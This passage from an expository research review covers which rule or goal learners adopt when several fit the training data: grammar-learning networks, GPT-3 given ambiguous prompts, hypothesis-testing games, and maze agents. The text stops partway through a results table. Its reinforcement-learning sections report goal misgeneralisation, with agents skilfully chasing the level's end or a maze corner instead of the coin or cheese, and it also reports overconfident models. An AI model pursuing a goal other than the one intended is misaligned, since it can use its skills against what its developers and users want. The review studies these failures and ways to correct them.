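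The evidence for the last step, from 1 billion to 30 billion words, is weaker because it comes from a single pretrained model, which had also seen a wider mix of text than the others. The linguistic rule is also not always the natural one. All the models had a strong tendency to classify sentences by whether each word was capitalised rather than by grammar, and many people shown the same examples would probably do the same. The result is therefore better evidence that pretraining moves models towards the rules language researchers usually want than that it makes them generalise as people do.

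### Rules that nobody tested

These experiments compare two rules at a time, but a model may prefer a third rule to both. If the third rule gives the same answers as one of the original two on every test item, the model will get the same score whichever of those matching rules it learned. For example, the transformers trained on four strings of letters seemed to follow the structural rule, which was to output the middle letter, until Wilson and Frank tested a rival rule, which was to count the letters and output the rarer one.

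The LSTMs in that experiment show a similar problem. None of the 100 networks followed the middle-letter rule throughout once the test included strings where the rarer letter was not in the middle. Results on strings where the middle letter differed from the fifth had suggested a clear preference for structure over position, since the median LSTM without attention gave the middle letter 87.5% of the time.

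Wilson and Frank then tried to make models more likely to learn the structural rule. They trained on 40 strings of different lengths, built by nesting matching pairs of letters around a central one, which ruled out the fifth-letter rule. All 100 transformers followed the counting rule on every test string. When short strings were more common than long ones, as they are in text produced by repeated nesting, 95 still did. Adding brackets to mark the nesting reduced these figures to 70 and 18, but no transformer followed the structural rule on every test string. With brackets, many convolutional networks appeared to follow it. However, the brackets had also created another rule that fit the training data, which was to output the letter with an opening bracket before it and a closing bracket after it.

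This does not show that transformers cannot learn structure from real language, and Wilson and Frank note that large pretrained ones evidently do. It does mean that a result on question formation needs a search for further rivals. In the 2018 fragments of English, at least one exists:

*If "who" or "that" comes before the first auxiliary, move the second auxiliary. Otherwise, move the first.*

This rule needs no knowledge of clauses, yet it fits every training question and picks the main auxiliary in every test sentence, because no subject in those fragments has more than one relative clause. The structural rule and its rival would differ on a longer sentence, such as "The newt who will see the yak who can sleep could swim". The structural rule gives "Could the newt who will see the yak who can sleep swim?", while the rival moves "can". The tense task offers a partial check, since a rule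 about moving auxiliaries cannot explain why a verb agrees with its subject.

### Which sentences lead to the structural rule

Early work on transformers suggested that they learned the linear rule for questions. In 2023, Murty and colleagues found that some switched to the structural rule if training continued long after their scores on familiar sentences had stopped improving. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2025) removed parts of trained transformers and found that a single model can contain separate subnetworks that follow the two kinds of rule.

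Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, asked which features of the training data determine the rule a model learns. They trained small transformers from scratch on the question task from 2018, using the same 50 random seeds for each version of the data. They thought the main factor was probably *centre embedding*, in which one clause interrupts another, as "that doesn't sleep" does in "The newt that doesn't sleep does swim". In a *right-branching* sentence, such as "The newt does see the yak that doesn't sleep", the extra clause comes at the end, so nearby words are a good guide to which verb goes with which noun. Centre embedding puts other words between a subject and its verb, which makes tracking the sentence's structure more useful for predicting the next word.

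The researchers could not include questions formed from centre-embedded sentences in the training data, because these would reveal the right rule. They varied the copying task instead. Copying a sentence does not show which auxiliary to move, so both rules still fitted all the data.

Every model scored 100% on new sentences like those in training. When the copying task contained only centre-embedded sentences, the models strongly favoured the structural rule on the withheld questions. When it contained only right-branching sentences, or when there was no copying task, none of the 50 runs learned the structural rule. Replacing as little as 1% of the centre-embedded sentences with right-branching ones made models noticeably less likely to learn the structural rule.

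Some of the models that failed learned the linear rule, while others learned neither rule. Models trained on 99% right-branching sentences and 1% centre-embedded ones consistently moved the first auxiliary. Those trained only on right-branching sentences picked the main auxiliary about 25% of the time, close to random guessing.

The tense task gave a similar result. The researchers could include centre-embedded sentences directly, as long as the subject and the nearest noun were both singular or both plural. With 5% centre embedding, most runs did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences. By 50%, most runs made the verb agree with its subject in both kinds of sentence.

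The variety of sentence structures in the copying task also mattered. Qin and colleagues counted the different structures, ignoring the words that filled them. With fewer than five centre-embedded structures, the models applied the structural rule to familiar structures but not to very different ones. With at least 50, they reliably applied it to both. Results were erratic for numbers in between.

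This is the best evidence here against the claim that models never choose the natural rule. The models had no sentence diagrams or pretraining, the question data fitted both rules, and the preference held in most of the many runs. The auxiliary-skipping rule above could also explain the scores on questions, but not the results on tense. However, the models were small and their sentences artificial, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to larger models.

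### The same training score, different rules

The 50 runs on each dataset differed only in their random seeds. Their scores were almost identical on familiar sentences but often differed on the withheld questions. On mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching sentences, some runs learned the structural rule, some learned the linear rule, and others kept switching between the two during training.

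Qin and colleagues measured this switching by testing each model every 2,000 training steps. If Acc_t is the share of withheld questions with the right auxiliary at test t, and |T| is the number of tests, the total variation is

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|

A run that stays at 100% or at 0% has a total variation of zero, while one that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of about 0.6. The stable runs all ended close to 100% or 0%, whatever the mixture, so each had settled on one rule. The unstable runs tended to end somewhere in between. An average of 50% across seeds could therefore mean that half the models follow each rule, rather than that each model follows each rule half the time.

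Testing at a different point in training can also reverse the conclusion. On the original 2018 data, every run scored 0% on the withheld questions around when its training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, levelled off. Many runs then began to move the main auxiliary, some with large swings back and forth. A researcher who stopped when the loss levelled off would have concluded that transformers always learn the linear rule, however many seeds they had used.

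Testing a single run can show how that particular model behaves, which may be all a developer needs to know before releasing it. But, as in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, it is weak evidence about what another run would learn. Even if 50 runs all give the same result, the method could still produce a different one almost 6% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer also cannot assume that the tested model will keep its rule through further training, or use its score on familiar data to detect a change.

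### Training on as much language as a child hears

Results from more realistic amounts of language are less encouraging. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) discusses two networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained on 10 million words from CHILDES, a collection of recorded conversations with children. The test measured which auxiliary each network gave a higher probability at the start of a question, and the networks' predictions tended to follow the linear rule.

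The same analysis covers models from the first BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. On tasks from Warstadt and colleagues' study, most scored below zero, meaning they preferred surface rules. Two versions of one entry, ELC-BERT, scored −0.01 and 0.10, which is close to no preference. This fits the 2020 finding that models pretrained on 100 million words can represent grammatical features but seldom favour them.

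*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) found a comparable gap in a related part of grammar, the link between a word such as "what" and the place where it belongs, as in "What did the newt eat?" A model trained on the full 100-million-word BabyLM collection learned a representation that different constructions partly shared, but it did not do so when trained on only as much data as a child gets.

Pretraining on more ordinary text seems to help. Qin and colleagues report that Mueller and Linzen pretrained transformers on collections including Wikipedia and CHILDES, then fine-tuned them on question formation, and that the models learned the structural rule after pretraining on enough natural language. But *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* notes that most positive results on question formation rely on synthetic data. Researchers can include as many centre-embedded sentences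 as they like in such data, while a child has to learn from whatever people happen to say.

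## Language models given ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt and then label a new case, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. A prompt usually holds so few examples that several rules fit all of them. Which rule the model follows depends mostly on what it learned in training, along with any hints in the rest of the prompt.

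### Sixteen reviews and two rules

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used real text to build prompts whose examples fit two rules equally well. One prompt contained eight positive film reviews labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, with no instructions. The labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. The model then had to label reviews on which the two rules disagree, such as a positive restaurant review.

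The researchers scored the answers by *h-accuracy*, the share of test items on which the model's answer f(x) matches the answer of a rule h:

h-accuracy = (1/|D_test|) Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)]

D_test is the set of test items, |D_test| is the number of items in it, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the test has five positive restaurant reviews and five negative film reviews. The sentiment rule labels the restaurant reviews 1 and the film reviews 0, and the topic rule does the reverse. If a model outputs 1 for four of the restaurant reviews and 0 for three of the film reviews, it matches the sentiment rule on seven of the ten items, so its sentiment-accuracy is 0.7 and its topic-accuracy is 0.3. The two accuracies always add up to 1 because the rules disagree on every test item and there are only two labels.

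A score near 0.5 may mean that the model has no preference or that it combines the two features, as in the rule "tank and sunny". Here the combined rule "positive and about a film" fits all sixteen examples and labels every test review 0, which also scores 0.5. Si and colleagues corrected for any general tendency to favour one label, but this may not fully separate the two cases.

They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the base version only to predict text, and had also trained the other, text-davinci-002, to follow written requests (*instruction tuning*). Each result is an average over three random sets of sixteen examples, with 1,200 test items. OpenAI has long since replaced both models.

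### What the two models preferred

Si and colleagues used datasets for four tasks. In each dataset, they paired the standard rule, which the labels normally follow, with several alternatives. The table gives average accuracy on the standard rule, so a figure below 50% means the model leaned towards the alternatives.

| Task | Standard rule | Alternative rules | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
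|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Is the review positive? | Topic, length, final punctuation, capitals, a particular word | 89% | 97% |
| Toxicity | Is the comment toxic? | Group mentioned, length, capitals | 46% | 46% |
| Inference | Does the first sentence imply the second? | Genre, length, negation, word overlap | 32% | 66% |
| Question answering | Does the passage make the answer "yes"? | Question word, question form, passage length, word overlap | 38% | 73% |

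Both models strongly favoured sentiment over most other features. When sentiment competed with final punctuation, for example, they followed sentiment at least 98% of the time. But when it competed with topic, the base model followed sentiment only 56% of the time, compared with 92% for the instruction-tuned model. On toxicity, neither model had a clear overall preference, although the base model somewhat favoured length and capital letters.

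On inference and question answering, the base model leaned towards what Si and colleagues call shallow features. One of these was word overlap, meaning whether every word of the second text also appears in the first, which the model followed about 70% of the time on inference. Its strongest preference on inference, at 88%, was for genre, meaning whether the sentences came from government documents or from a source such as fiction. Genre is hardly a shallow feature, and a person who saw government sentences labelled 1 and sentences from novels labelled 0 might well go by genre too. Without the genre comparisons, the model's average preference for shallow features on inference falls from 68% to about 55%, so the result is weaker evidence of unnatural generalisation than the 68% average suggests.

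The instruction-tuned model mostly followed the standard rule on these two tasks. Instruction tuning is a plausible cause, and Si and colleagues suggest it may have exposed the model to similar tasks. But the two versions also differed in their pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning. It also covers only one model of each kind, and another training run might have produced different preferences, as sometimes happened with the grammar learners.

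### Telling the model which rule to use

Si and colleagues then changed the prompts to favour one rule, in four ways:

- Label words: replace 1 and 0 with words such as "positive" and "negative".
- Instruction: describe the intended rule at the start of the prompt.
- Explanations: add a reason to each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark."
- Contrary examples: replace half the examples with ones that only the intended rule labels correctly.

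The first row of the next table gives the average accuracy on the intended rule in the original prompts, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. The columns for the standard rule leave out the sentiment task, where both models already followed that rule.

| Change to the prompt | Base, towards standard rule | Tuned, towards standard rule | Base, towards alternative | Tuned, towards alternative |
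|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Contrary examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on the base model and a much larger effect on the tuned one. But when told to use the alternative rule, the tuned model did so only about 55% of the time on average. Si and colleagues concluded that such changes to the prompt work poorly when the model already strongly favours another rule.

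The results for individual rules suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The next table shows how often the tuned model followed the alternative rule when the prompt favoured it.

| Alternative rule (and standard rule) | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Contrary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (sentiment) | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Final punctuation (sentiment) | 0.9% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |
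| Genre (implication) | 34.1% | 96.6% | 75.8% | 83.9% | 75.7% |
| Word overlap (implication) | 39.2% | 36.1% | 35.4% | 42.3% | 51.9% |

The tuned model strongly preferred sentiment to topic, but a one-line instruction almost completely reversed that preference. Its preference for implication over word overlap was much weaker, yet the same kind of instruction did not change it. Si and colleagues suspect that features such as word overlap are harder for models to recognise. If so, the model may have been unable to apply the intended rule, rather than strongly preferring another.

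The contrary examples for punctuation gave the most striking result. The punctuation rule fitted all sixteen labels and the sentiment rule fitted only eight, so the two were no longer tied, but the model still followed sentiment 98% of the time. A strong preference is helpful when it matches what the user wants, but here it outweighed clear evidence that the user wanted something else.

### What people infer from ambiguous examples

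Si and colleagues did not test people, so their results show how often the models followed the rules dataset builders intended. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same ambiguous prompts. Each sentence had two features that could determine its label. For instance, "Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio" contains both a proper noun and a negation. Each prompt gave one example of each label, and its instruction did not name the relevant category.

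On five of the six features, people scored about 50%, which suggests that they had no shared preference for a model to match. When the relevant feature was negation, people got every answer right but the models did not. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people in a way that it did not to these models. This is a small experiment on old models, but it is useful because it measures the human preference instead of assuming it.

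Tamkin and colleagues also tested models and people with up to twenty examples, enough to make the right rule almost certain. In this test, text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, some of whom may have been tired or distracted. Training on human feedback greatly helped the largest model but hurt a smaller one, so both model size and this training seemed to matter.

They then fine-tuned the largest base model on 272 ambiguous prompts covering four of the features. Afterwards, it did as well as text-davinci-002 on the two features left out of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on similar but unambiguous prompts did not improve its performance. Developers can therefore train a model to work out from further examples which rule a user means, but the result does not show which rule the model will choose without them.

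The common assumption that people favour the shortest rule is uncertain. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) compares GPT-4 with people learning logical rules from examples. GPT-4 described longer rules than a Bayesian model built to favour short ones, and the study raises the possibility that people use longer rules too. GPT-4's descriptions also closely matched how it classified objects, so asking a model for its rule can sometimes be informative.

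### Does the sentiment result refute "never"?

A choice between sentiment and final punctuation is a better test of whether models ever choose the natural rule than a choice between sentiment and topic. A person could reasonably sort positive film reviews from negative restaurant reviews by either sentiment or topic, but few people who read sixteen reviews would conclude that the labels depended on exclamation marks. Sentiment and punctuation fitted the examples equally well, and both models overwhelmingly chose sentiment. If people would do the same, the claim that models never choose the natural rule is false for these two models.

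A model may recognise sentiment classification as a familiar task instead of working out a rule from the examples, because the text it learned from includes many website reviews with ratings beside them. Si and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this explanation, in which models largely ignored how the examples paired inputs with labels. They also say they cannot yet explain how pretraining produces the preferences they found.

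The "never" claim is about which rule a model chooses, whatever the reason, so it is still wrong if the model chooses a rule because it is familiar. People also rely on what they already know. But familiarity does limit how far the result extends. A model that picks sentiment because it has seen thousands of sentiment tasks may do much worse on a task that is new to it, such as judging a kind of work that nobody has written about. In the grammar experiments, too, models came to prefer linguistic rules only after a great deal of pretraining.

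### Finding a hidden rule by experiment

Nobody appears to have repeated Si and colleagues' experiment on recent models. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on 2023 work with GPT models to describe a preference for sentiment over particular words. The closest recent evidence comes from games in which the first examples fit many rules, but the model can test further cases to eliminate some of them.

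Most of these games derive from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, then let them propose other triples and told them whether each one followed it. The rule was "any three increasing numbers". People tended to guess a narrower rule first, such as "even numbers increasing by two", and then test triples such as 8, 10, 12. That triple fits both rules, so it cannot show that the guess is too narrow, as 1, 2, 3 would by getting a "yes" even though it doesn't fit the guess. Six people gave the right rule at their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually.

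Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a version of this game with eleven models, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. One starting triple was 79, 43, 31, which fits "all prime", "never increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". Each of these four rules was the hidden rule in a separate game. A model that always made the same first guess from a given triple would therefore guess right the first time in at most a quarter of the games, and would have to find the other rules by testing.

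The models had up to 45 turns, and a game counted as a success if any guess was right. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B, a small model run with its reasoning mode off, to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that did not, and the ratio of non-fitting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Among Wason's participants, this ratio averaged 1.79 for those whose first guess was right and 0.24 for the rest, though he used only one rule.

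Models that tried harder to disprove their guesses generally succeeded more often, but other factors mattered too. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, although it proposed fewer triples that broke its guess. Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts based on methods that help people, one of which told the model to reverse some property of its last triple. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, the two prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. For the other five, one prompt raised the average from 19% to 25% and the other lowered it to 13%.

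### When guesses turn to spelling

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used words instead of numbers. In one game, the model was given the names of a bat, a bird and a tarsier, a small primate, and the hidden rule was "animal". It could test three more items at a time, for up to 20 turns. Across 100 games, the success rates of 12 models ranged from 12% for GPT-5-Nano to 75% for GPT-5.2-Chat. GPT-5.2-Chat predicted a fit with its guess in only 27% of its tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning.

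In this game, the researchers deliberately drew the first three items from a narrower category than the hidden one, so a sensible first guess would usually be too narrow. A person who saw a bat, a bird and a tarsier might also start with "vertebrate". A model can therefore fail without having generalised unnaturally. The success rates mostly measure how well models recover from such guesses, and are weaker evidence of whether the models' first guesses are like a person's.

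Some of the models' guesses were about the words rather than the things they name, such as "all items start with the letter a" or "all items have exactly three vowels". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost, and GLM-5 did so in 98%. For most of the stronger models, these guesses were clearly more common in lost games than in won ones.

The counts cover whole games, so they don't show whether the models lost because they tried surface rules or turned to spelling only after their guesses about meaning had failed. A lost game also runs to the full 20 turns, which gives a model more chances to make an odd guess. If the models did try meaning first, surface features were a last resort for them, whereas the base GPT-3 sometimes used them as a first choice.

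### Familiar rules and overconfidence

A card game gives more direct evidence that familiarity matters. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) tested models from seven laboratories on 26 hidden rules about which card a player may put down next. Each round lasted up to 30 turns, and models scored more for finding the rule early but lost two points for each wrong guess. Even a perfect player would score less than 30, because finding a rule takes some turns. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 17.3 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0. The weakest models scored between 11 and 12.

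Models generally had more trouble finding rules that needed more complicated computer code. But they found "only face cards" more easily than "only aces, twos and threes", even though the code for the two is equally complex. Louapre says the same is true of people. In this case, familiarity makes models more likely to choose the rule people would, because both already have the concept of a face card. Familiarity would not help with a rule that matched no existing concept.

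In this game, the model sometimes cannot tell two rules apart, whichever cards it plays. If the hidden rule is "the same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red, only red cards can ever follow, so the rule "only red cards" allows the same cards for the rest of the round. The benchmark, which Hugging Face published, therefore accepts either rule.

Most of the models were also far too sure of their guesses. When they reported 80% confidence in a rule, they were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro was an exception, and when it reported high confidence, that confidence was close to its actual accuracy. Overconfidence could undermine Arbital's proposal that a learner should ask its user when several concepts fit the examples, because a model that is 80% sure of a rule when it should be 20% sure may not ask.

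## Maze agents: which goal is learned when several earn the same reward

Two goals are tied if a reinforcement learning agent pursuing either one would have earned the same reward in every training level. Testing the agent in new levels where the goals lead to different places shows which one it learned.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged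 the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*. Outside training, the agent remains competent but earns little reward, because it pursues a different goal that also earned reward in training. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues argue that this failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

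Skill may carry over to new levels more readily than the goal does. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent that is robustly capable in an environment must have learned how that environment works. But the proof takes the agent's goal as given, so it doesn't show that the agent has learned the intended one.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) wrote a script that only moved or jumped to the right, and it got the moved coin in 55.50% of levels. Their trained agent got it in 59.13%. They attributed the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, and in one level they found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

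"Go right" and "go to the wall" also earned the same reward in training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which supports "go right". But the agent's *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The policy and the critic had therefore learned to respond to different things, although both were trained on the same reward.

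### What a person would infer

"Go right" may be a natural goal to infer from the training levels. A person who saw only those levels would see a character run to the far end, where the level finished, and could reasonably conclude that the aim was to complete the level and that the coin marked the finish. Someone else might think the aim was to get the coin, because coins are valuable in most games. Langosco and colleagues did not ask people which goal they would infer, so their result is strong evidence that agents can miss the intended goal, but weaker evidence that they miss the one people would find natural.

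*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about the experiment, suggests that agents tend to learn the simplest goal that works in training. "Go to the end" is simpler to specify than "pick up the coin and go to the end", so more settings of the network's weights should produce it. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. The post reports no experiment that decides between these explanations.

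### How many levels it takes to settle the matter

In CoinRun, agents were much more likely to go for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. That was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. The mouse learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training mazes. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, the mouse learned to go to the cheese when the two were apart in 1% of training mazes.

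They also proved that training can fail to correct the wrong goal when the two goals differ in only a small share of levels. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 in any level, and the goals differ in 2% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.02 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.05 of the best possible average, the agent may never learn to correct this mistake.

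One remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, a shortfall known as *regret*. The corner-seeking mouse's regret is almost zero in most mazes but high in the few where the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those. In the corner game, every version of this method tested worked when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese outside the corner. In a harder game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. Developers also need levels where the goals earn different rewards, or a way to generate them, and the reward must be correct in those levels.

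Armstrong and colleagues instead let a person choose the goal, much as Arbital proposed. Their system used unrewarded images from 50 new CoinRun levels to produce two candidate goals, "coin" and "right", and a person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is only weak evidence that the approach would work elsewhere, because Aligned AI was testing its own method and used a single game.

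### When colour and shape compete

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in mazes where the red line didn't block the way to it. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version and found a different explanation. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either grid, but it can then mistake a red line for its goal if it uses the red grid, or a green line if it uses the green grid.

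The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line, but others still chose the gem. Agents that preferred green lines to red ones also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second. The apparent choice between colour and shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel. As with the rarer-letter rule that Wilson and Frank discovered, neither of the rules being tested described what the learner was doing. People would be unlikely to think of a rule based on colour channels, because they do not see the three channels separately.

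### Brown and Young's mazes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used similar mazes to ask whether an agent's goals can be predicted from its training. An agent trained to reach a red cross could have learned to seek any red object, any cross, or only red crosses.

The mazes were 8-by-8 grids in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent saw the maze as a picture and could move up, down, left or right. It got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and the attempt ended after 200 steps. The 12 possible goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

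Brown and Young first trained one agent on each object. They then made eight copies of each agent, one for each red or black object, and trained each copy on that object as a second goal. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each use one colour channel, so the results should be similar. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. Adding green and two new shapes gave 24 objects and therefore 276 possible pairs. They tested each agent on every pair in 100 mazes.

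### One score per object

Brown and Young tested whether each agent's choices fit a single score for each object. Under their rule, the probability that an agent chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Suppose a red cross scores 2, a blue cross 1 and a black ring 0. The agent should choose the red cross over the blue one with probability σ(1), or about 73%, and the blue cross over the black ring with the same probability. Those two probabilities determine the third, so the agent must choose the red cross over the black ring with probability σ(2), or about 88%. If it usually chose the ring over the red cross, no set of scores could fit all three results.

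For each agent, the researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, repeating this until they had held out every pair once. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. This excludes pairs where the agent chose the two objects about equally often. The figure is an average over nearly 300 agents, including others that Brown and Young trained with a second, unrewarded object in some mazes.

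Training did not require the 108 main agents to be this consistent. They saw only one object at a time, so an agent could have preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to black diamonds, and black diamonds to red crosses without losing any reward.

An agent that simply headed for whatever most strongly activated a few visual detectors would also produce consistent scores, so the result is less surprising if the agents work this way. Some scores may reflect how easily an agent can detect an object rather than how much it favours that object. Black objects, for example, may be harder to detect because they are the same colour as the walls.

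Averaging over 100 mazes can also hide the effect of the layout. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with cheese near the top right corner. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers could predict which it would do with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close by. They also found 11 channels inside the network that tracked the cheese's location, and changing a single number in one of them often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. It may therefore be a mistake to describe such an agent as having one goal, since it had two and the maze affected which one it followed.

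### Shape, persistence and order

The first of three patterns Brown and Young found in the scores was that shape usually outweighed colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared little about diamonds. When the researchers later estimated how strongly each feature affects learning, the cross scored highest, at 8.9, followed by the ring and the plus at 6.1 each. Blue (4.8) and red (4.5) were both ahead of the diamond (3.5), and black was far behind (1.6). Shape therefore outweighed colour on average, but that average doesn't reliably predict which feature an agent will prefer in a particular pair. The AlexNet classifiers that Hermann and Lampinen trained tended to favour colour over shape.

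Second, goals learned early persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned reward in the second stage. The same was true across the two-stage agents as a group.

Third, already favouring one feature made it harder for an agent to learn another. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to favour red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Going for red was enough to reach the new goal, so the agent had little need to learn about its shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

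The order of training matters when two goals share a feature. In such cases, agents were often much less likely to favour crosses if the cross came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

### Predicting goals from training

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, tries to predict an agent's choices from the list of objects it trained on, without examining the agent. It replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training would change them. The steps are:

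1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if not.
2. Calculate the object's value as v = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of ten latent variables, and S is a fixed table that controls how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another.
3. Convert the value of the training goal into p = σ(v), the probability that the agent reaches it before time runs out.
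4. Adjust w in 100 small steps to increase the objective J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).
5. If there is a second stage, repeat the process with the new goal, starting from the w that the first stage produced.
6. For a test with objects A and B, predict that the agent reaches A first with probability e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1). The 1 in the denominator allows for the agent reaching neither.

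The first term of J favours reaching the goal. The second is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half, so it stops p from rising all the way to 1. The constant τ sets the balance between them. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the slope of the objective is

∇J = (1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

This is zero when v = 1/τ, so training moves the goal's value towards that fixed target and then stops changing it. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a target of about 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

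A simplified example shows how this produces persistence and blocking. Suppose the target is 1.4, every feature starts at 0 and learns equally fast, and training on one feature has no effect on others. Training on a red cross then raises "red" and "cross" to 0.7 each. If the agent has first trained on a red diamond, "red" is already at 0.7, so "red" and "cross" share only the remaining 0.7.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
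|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the diamond keeps its value, red gains more, and the cross gets half the value it would have had alone. The red diamond is worth 1.75 and the red cross 1.4, so this simplified agent would pick the red diamond, its old goal, over the red cross, its current one, about 59% of the time.

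### How well the predictions work

The table S, the constant τ and the starting value of w together contain 57 adjustable numbers. Brown and Young chose them to make the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible, using the same values for all 298 agents, including those trained with an unrewarded object. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p̂ log(p̂/q), which is zero when the predicted share of each outcome, q, equals the observed share, p̂.

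The first column below shows results for training sequences held out from the fitting. For the second, the researchers fitted the method only to agents trained in one stage, then tested it on agents trained in two stages.

| Method | Held-out sequences | One stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
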